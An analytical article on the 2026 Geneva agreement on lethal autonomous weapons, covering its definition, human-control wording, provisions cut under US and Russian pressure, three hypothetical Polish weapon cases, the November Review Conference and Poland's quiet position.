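Poland and its neighbours said little in public about limits on autonomous weapons in 2026, but none of them blocked the text that the Geneva group had spent three years writing. The group adopted it by consensus on the night of 4 September. That afternoon the chair, In den Bosch, had suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight and still count as the same day's. The meeting evidently did run past midnight, because Human Rights Watch (2026) dated the end of the talks to the early hours of 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement later that day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

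The text is a non-binding list of elements for a possible agreement. The group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what work should follow. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal duties and that "must" only restates duties a state already has. On that reading, Poland took on no new legal duties in September. Its existing duties are broader than Türkiye's because Poland is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and Türkiye is not.

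### What the group agreed

A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read the group's understanding of its definition into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition is based on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

He also said that a weapon is a LAWS if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack give it only a category of targets and it works out for itself which objects to identify, select and engage. It is not a LAWS if those people have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

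This is close to the distinction the United States proposed in March. It also deals with Pakistan's warning about preloaded target profiles, because a profile describes a category. It might not settle every case. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would probably count as a LAWS, because its operators sent it to a petrol station, which is a place rather than a group of targets, but Russia could still dispute that.

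The text still prohibits LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, as the March draft did, and regulates the rest. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Switzerland thought that the chair's latest version kept this two-tier approach, and the American delegate largely agreed.

The provisions on the human role took more work. The group agreed that armies need "control and human judgement" to use LAWS lawfully, whereas earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel had said earlier in the week that the order mattered because the old phrase could lead people to expect someone to control the weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of control and that keeping human judgement is the essential thing. In the British view, software that stops a drone from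 leaving its assigned area is a form of control, even though nobody exercises it during the flight. Human Rights Watch told delegates in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it wanted "human" attached to both words.

On this question the ICRC's position was closer to the armies' than its call for new bans might suggest. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC considered all the measures under discussion, such as the limits on area and duration, to be necessary, though the details could vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, a view that would let an army choose among them.

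Other provisions cover the weapon's whole life. When In den Bosch presented the report to the conference's preparatory committee, he described a broad range of measures to reduce risk, all based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances (the United Nations transcript). States must also review the legality of these weapons in line with their own obligations. The last provisions concern responsibility and accountability. For Thursday's draft, In den Bosch had already shortened a paragraph near the end to avoid interfering in what he called "internal matters".

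### What the group cut

The adopted text is weaker than the draft from the start of the week. The table shows the main losses, mostly taken from Human Rights Watch's list.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law | States to refrain | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | Mentioned | No mention |
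| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | People to assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties | No mention |
| Performance | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | People must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |

Human Rights Watch may slightly overstate how much was lost on applicable law. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that control and human judgement serve to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase close to the convention's preamble. The British delegate thought such wording would cover all relevant legal obligations. Human rights groups had wanted an explicit reference that nobody could later dispute, but did not get one.

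In den Bosch removed the paragraph on production himself. He told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that he thought "should" might weaken duties states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted this. The removal may be the most useful of the cuts for Poland, because the paragraph concerned what the defence ministry could build and stockpile.

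The wording on predictability stayed in the draft longer. On Thursday, 3 September, In den Bosch tried to save one paragraph by explaining its terms, which some delegations did not recognise from humanitarian law. Armenia welcomed the same draft's safeguards on reliability. The decisive bargaining then took place largely in private. In den Bosch planned an informal meeting for that evening, and UNODA lists no formal session for Friday morning.

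Three weeks later, the Washington Post published an account of that bargaining, based on three people familiar with the talks. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Broń oparta na AI nie musi być „godna zaufania”* (2026), a Polish agency summary, the United States and Russia refused clauses requiring autonomous weapons to behave in a "predictable" and "trustworthy" way. They also forced out the requirement to consider ethics and a clause for people to review targets chosen by AI. The Polish phrase for "trustworthy" can also translate "reliable", the word on Human Rights Watch's list, so both accounts probably describe the same deletion.

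Human Rights Watch also named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, which makes the newspaper's account more credible. But its list does not mention a clause on reviewing targets, so the claim about it depends on the newspaper's anonymous sources. One of them said the talks turned aggressive on the last day, and that smaller delegations could only watch in a daze while well-prepared Russian and American lawyers pushed their changes through. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer requests for comment.

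Russia and the United States had both sounded more positive on Thursday. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction but wanted further "fine-tuning". The American delegate described the remaining work on the law as a technical exercise in stating existing legal principles correctly and clearly distinguishing them from anything else.

There is a case for dropping "predictable", since the word has no agreed meaning in humanitarian law and no army can predict every effect of an ordinary shell either. But armies routinely require reliability when they buy equipment, and it's hard to see why a non-binding text could not mention it. The replacement wording is also easier to satisfy. A commander can understand that a drone picks the wrong vehicle one time in twenty, but if the text still required reliable systems, the commander's government would have to defend that error rate.

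At the preparatory committee, Austria's delegate called the text's level of ambition "quite below our expectations" and said that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute after three years of work. The delegate still considered the agreement on core elements a real achievement. In den Bosch had just called the same text "a monumental result". He said that consensus requires every delegation to make concessions, that no delegation had got its preferred outcome, and that the work would continue.

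He explains why the text is thinner but does not answer Austria's complaint that a few governments made most of the late changes. His defence is stronger on what would have happened otherwise. Without those concessions, the group would probably have had no agreed text, and Austria would have gone into November with a chair's draft that any government could disown.

### An automatic gun guarding a base

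Suppose Poland places an anti-drone gun beside an air base. An officer allows it to fire by itself for an hour at small, slow objects in one sector of the sky.

The gun falls under the characterisation because the officer has described a category of targets and the gun chooses the individual drones. Its defensive purpose makes no difference. It would probably count even if the crew normally approved every shot, as long as it could also fire without approval, because In den Bosch's test is what a system can do. Poland might object that a gun that shoots down drones is not "lethal". In den Bosch addressed this only briefly, saying that one part of the definition concerns effects but that any system with the relevant capability counts once somebody uses it.

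The group did not forbid such guns, and a gun that hits drones is not inherently indiscriminate. A particular use could still be unlawful, for example if a rescue helicopter regularly crossed the sector or the shells came down on a housing estate.

If Poland followed the text, it would test the gun and review its legality, train the crew, and have an officer set the sector, the hours and the type of target. Someone would need to be able to switch the gun off, but nobody would have to approve each shot. A proposal in the earlier debate would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence crew may have only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Türkiye recorded before the adoption that the text does not require constant direct control. Even a stricter version would leave Poland room to use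 the gun, since the crew could still shut it down between two waves of drones even if they could not stop a single shot.

SAN, Poland's planned anti-drone system, would probably fall outside the characterisation if its software only recommends targets and a soldier must choose each one. Adding an automatic mode would bring it within the characterisation, with the consequences just described.

### A loitering munition whose operator picks the target

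An operator watches the video from a munition such as the Warmate, sees a self-propelled gun and selects it. The software then steers the munition into the gun, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

This munition falls outside the characterisation because a person has determined the target. It would stay outside if the operator marked a formation of four vehicles and left the software to choose one of them. It would come under the characterisation if the operator instructed it to attack any self-propelled gun in the valley. The difference is that somebody has seen the four vehicles and judged them to be a lawful target.

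The group's prohibitions and measures on LAWS therefore don't apply to it. Poland would have to do what it already does with other weapons: review a new model before using it, distinguish civilians from fighters, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian and the operator can still stop it.

This result could change if the munition loses sight of the self-propelled gun in smoke and searches for it again. If the software then accepts any vehicle of roughly the right shape, it has arguably selected a new target. Poland could avoid the problem by programming the munition to break off unless it recognises the same vehicle.

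The capability test causes the other problem. A manufacturer could add a mode in which the munition searches for targets by itself, and the army might buy the munition without intending to use that mode. The characterisation could then cover the whole stock, even in attacks where an operator picks the target, because the munitions can still search by themselves. In den Bosch's explanation of specific targets suggests that such attacks would not be covered, but he did not say which consideration takes priority. A cautious army would keep the search software off munitions that don't need it.

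### A drone that finds vehicles by itself

The third weapon is clearly a LAWS. It is a drone that flies to a stretch of the front, searches for armoured vehicles and attacks one without human approval.

The drone is not forbidden as such either. Whether Poland could use it lawfully would depend on what the software can distinguish and on who is in the area. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for an armoured one, it would have about a 5% chance of misidentifying at least one vehicle in an evacuated strip containing five civilian vehicles. Along a motorway with 2,000 cars, it would misidentify about 20, and a commander who knew this could hardly claim to have limited the drone's effects to military targets.

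Before launch, the commander would therefore have to judge the anticipated effects in that place at that time and restrict the area, duration and type of target accordingly. The drone could not extend its own mission. According to Türkiye, the relevant paragraph permits autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised in advance, so the drone could choose its route but could not switch to attacking lorries if it found no tanks. Poland would also need a way to neutralise the drone, most likely a timer that makes it crash or disarm itself, because a jammed drone cannot receive an order to stop.

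Two provisions left out of the text would have restricted this drone much more. The first would have required people to review every target the AI chose, so the drone could not have attacked after losing its link. The second, which the ICRC wanted to bring back, would have limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, so this limit would have hindered Polish attacks on supply convoys considerably, but attacks on armoured vehicles only a little.

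The cases suggest that the text bears on the reported Polish worry in only one respect. It does not restrict guided munitions, and it permits automatic guns. It would make drones that search for targets deep behind the front difficult to use, though most of that difficulty comes from existing humanitarian law. Now that the production paragraph has been removed, the text would not stop Polish engineers from developing any of these weapons.

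### Five days in November

The Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to open negotiations based on the text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them members of the convention. By November Rzeczpospolita, citing Reuters, put the number of states that wanted binding rules quickly at almost 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them and wanted a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

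Russia began delaying the talks on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Russia had repeated its March condition about non-governmental groups and insisted that the arrangement set no precedent. That left it free to reopen the matter in November. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up the talks on Friday, the last scheduled day.

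The delegates worked through the night and finished just before five on Saturday morning. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference decided instead that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work will take two years, until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). States are to work out which autonomous weapons they should ban under humanitarian law and which they need only restrict. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

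Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Løvold, called this "an empty agreement", which is slightly too harsh. The group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one as under the 2023 mandate. In September Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. A binding protocol is still possible. But Russia gave up very little, since it can object to any sentence of the instrument over the next two years and then to its adoption as a protocol.

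American conduct in November is harder to judge. Løvold blames both countries in his title, but in his account of the final hours, Russia refused the word "negotiate". Because Russia objected, the United States did not have to show whether it would have blocked the mandate alone.

### What Poland did

The same rule protected any other government that disliked the idea of a treaty, possibly including Poland. No Polish statement from the September session or the Review Conference is known. Poland was not among the 15 delegations that reacted to the revised draft before lunch on 3 September, but at least eight others were still waiting to speak at the break, so Poland may have spoken later. The next day, only Türkiye took the floor when In den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition. Poland could also have made its views known at the informal consultations on 14, 18 and 25 August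 or at the evening meetings.

It is unclear whether Poland was one of the 76 states that supported negotiations in September or the almost 100 that wanted binding rules in November. If it was in neither group, it belonged to a shrinking group of states. In September, 58 members of the convention had not backed negotiations. If nearly all the states in the November count were members, only about 30 members had still not backed binding rules.

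Poland's only certain action was to let both decisions pass. It could have blocked the September text, which included limits on drones that choose their own targets, but did not. In November it accepted two more years of work on an instrument that may turn out to be binding. Both decisions would have been equally acceptable to a government that wants standards without a treaty and to one that wants a treaty and was waiting for Russia to give way.
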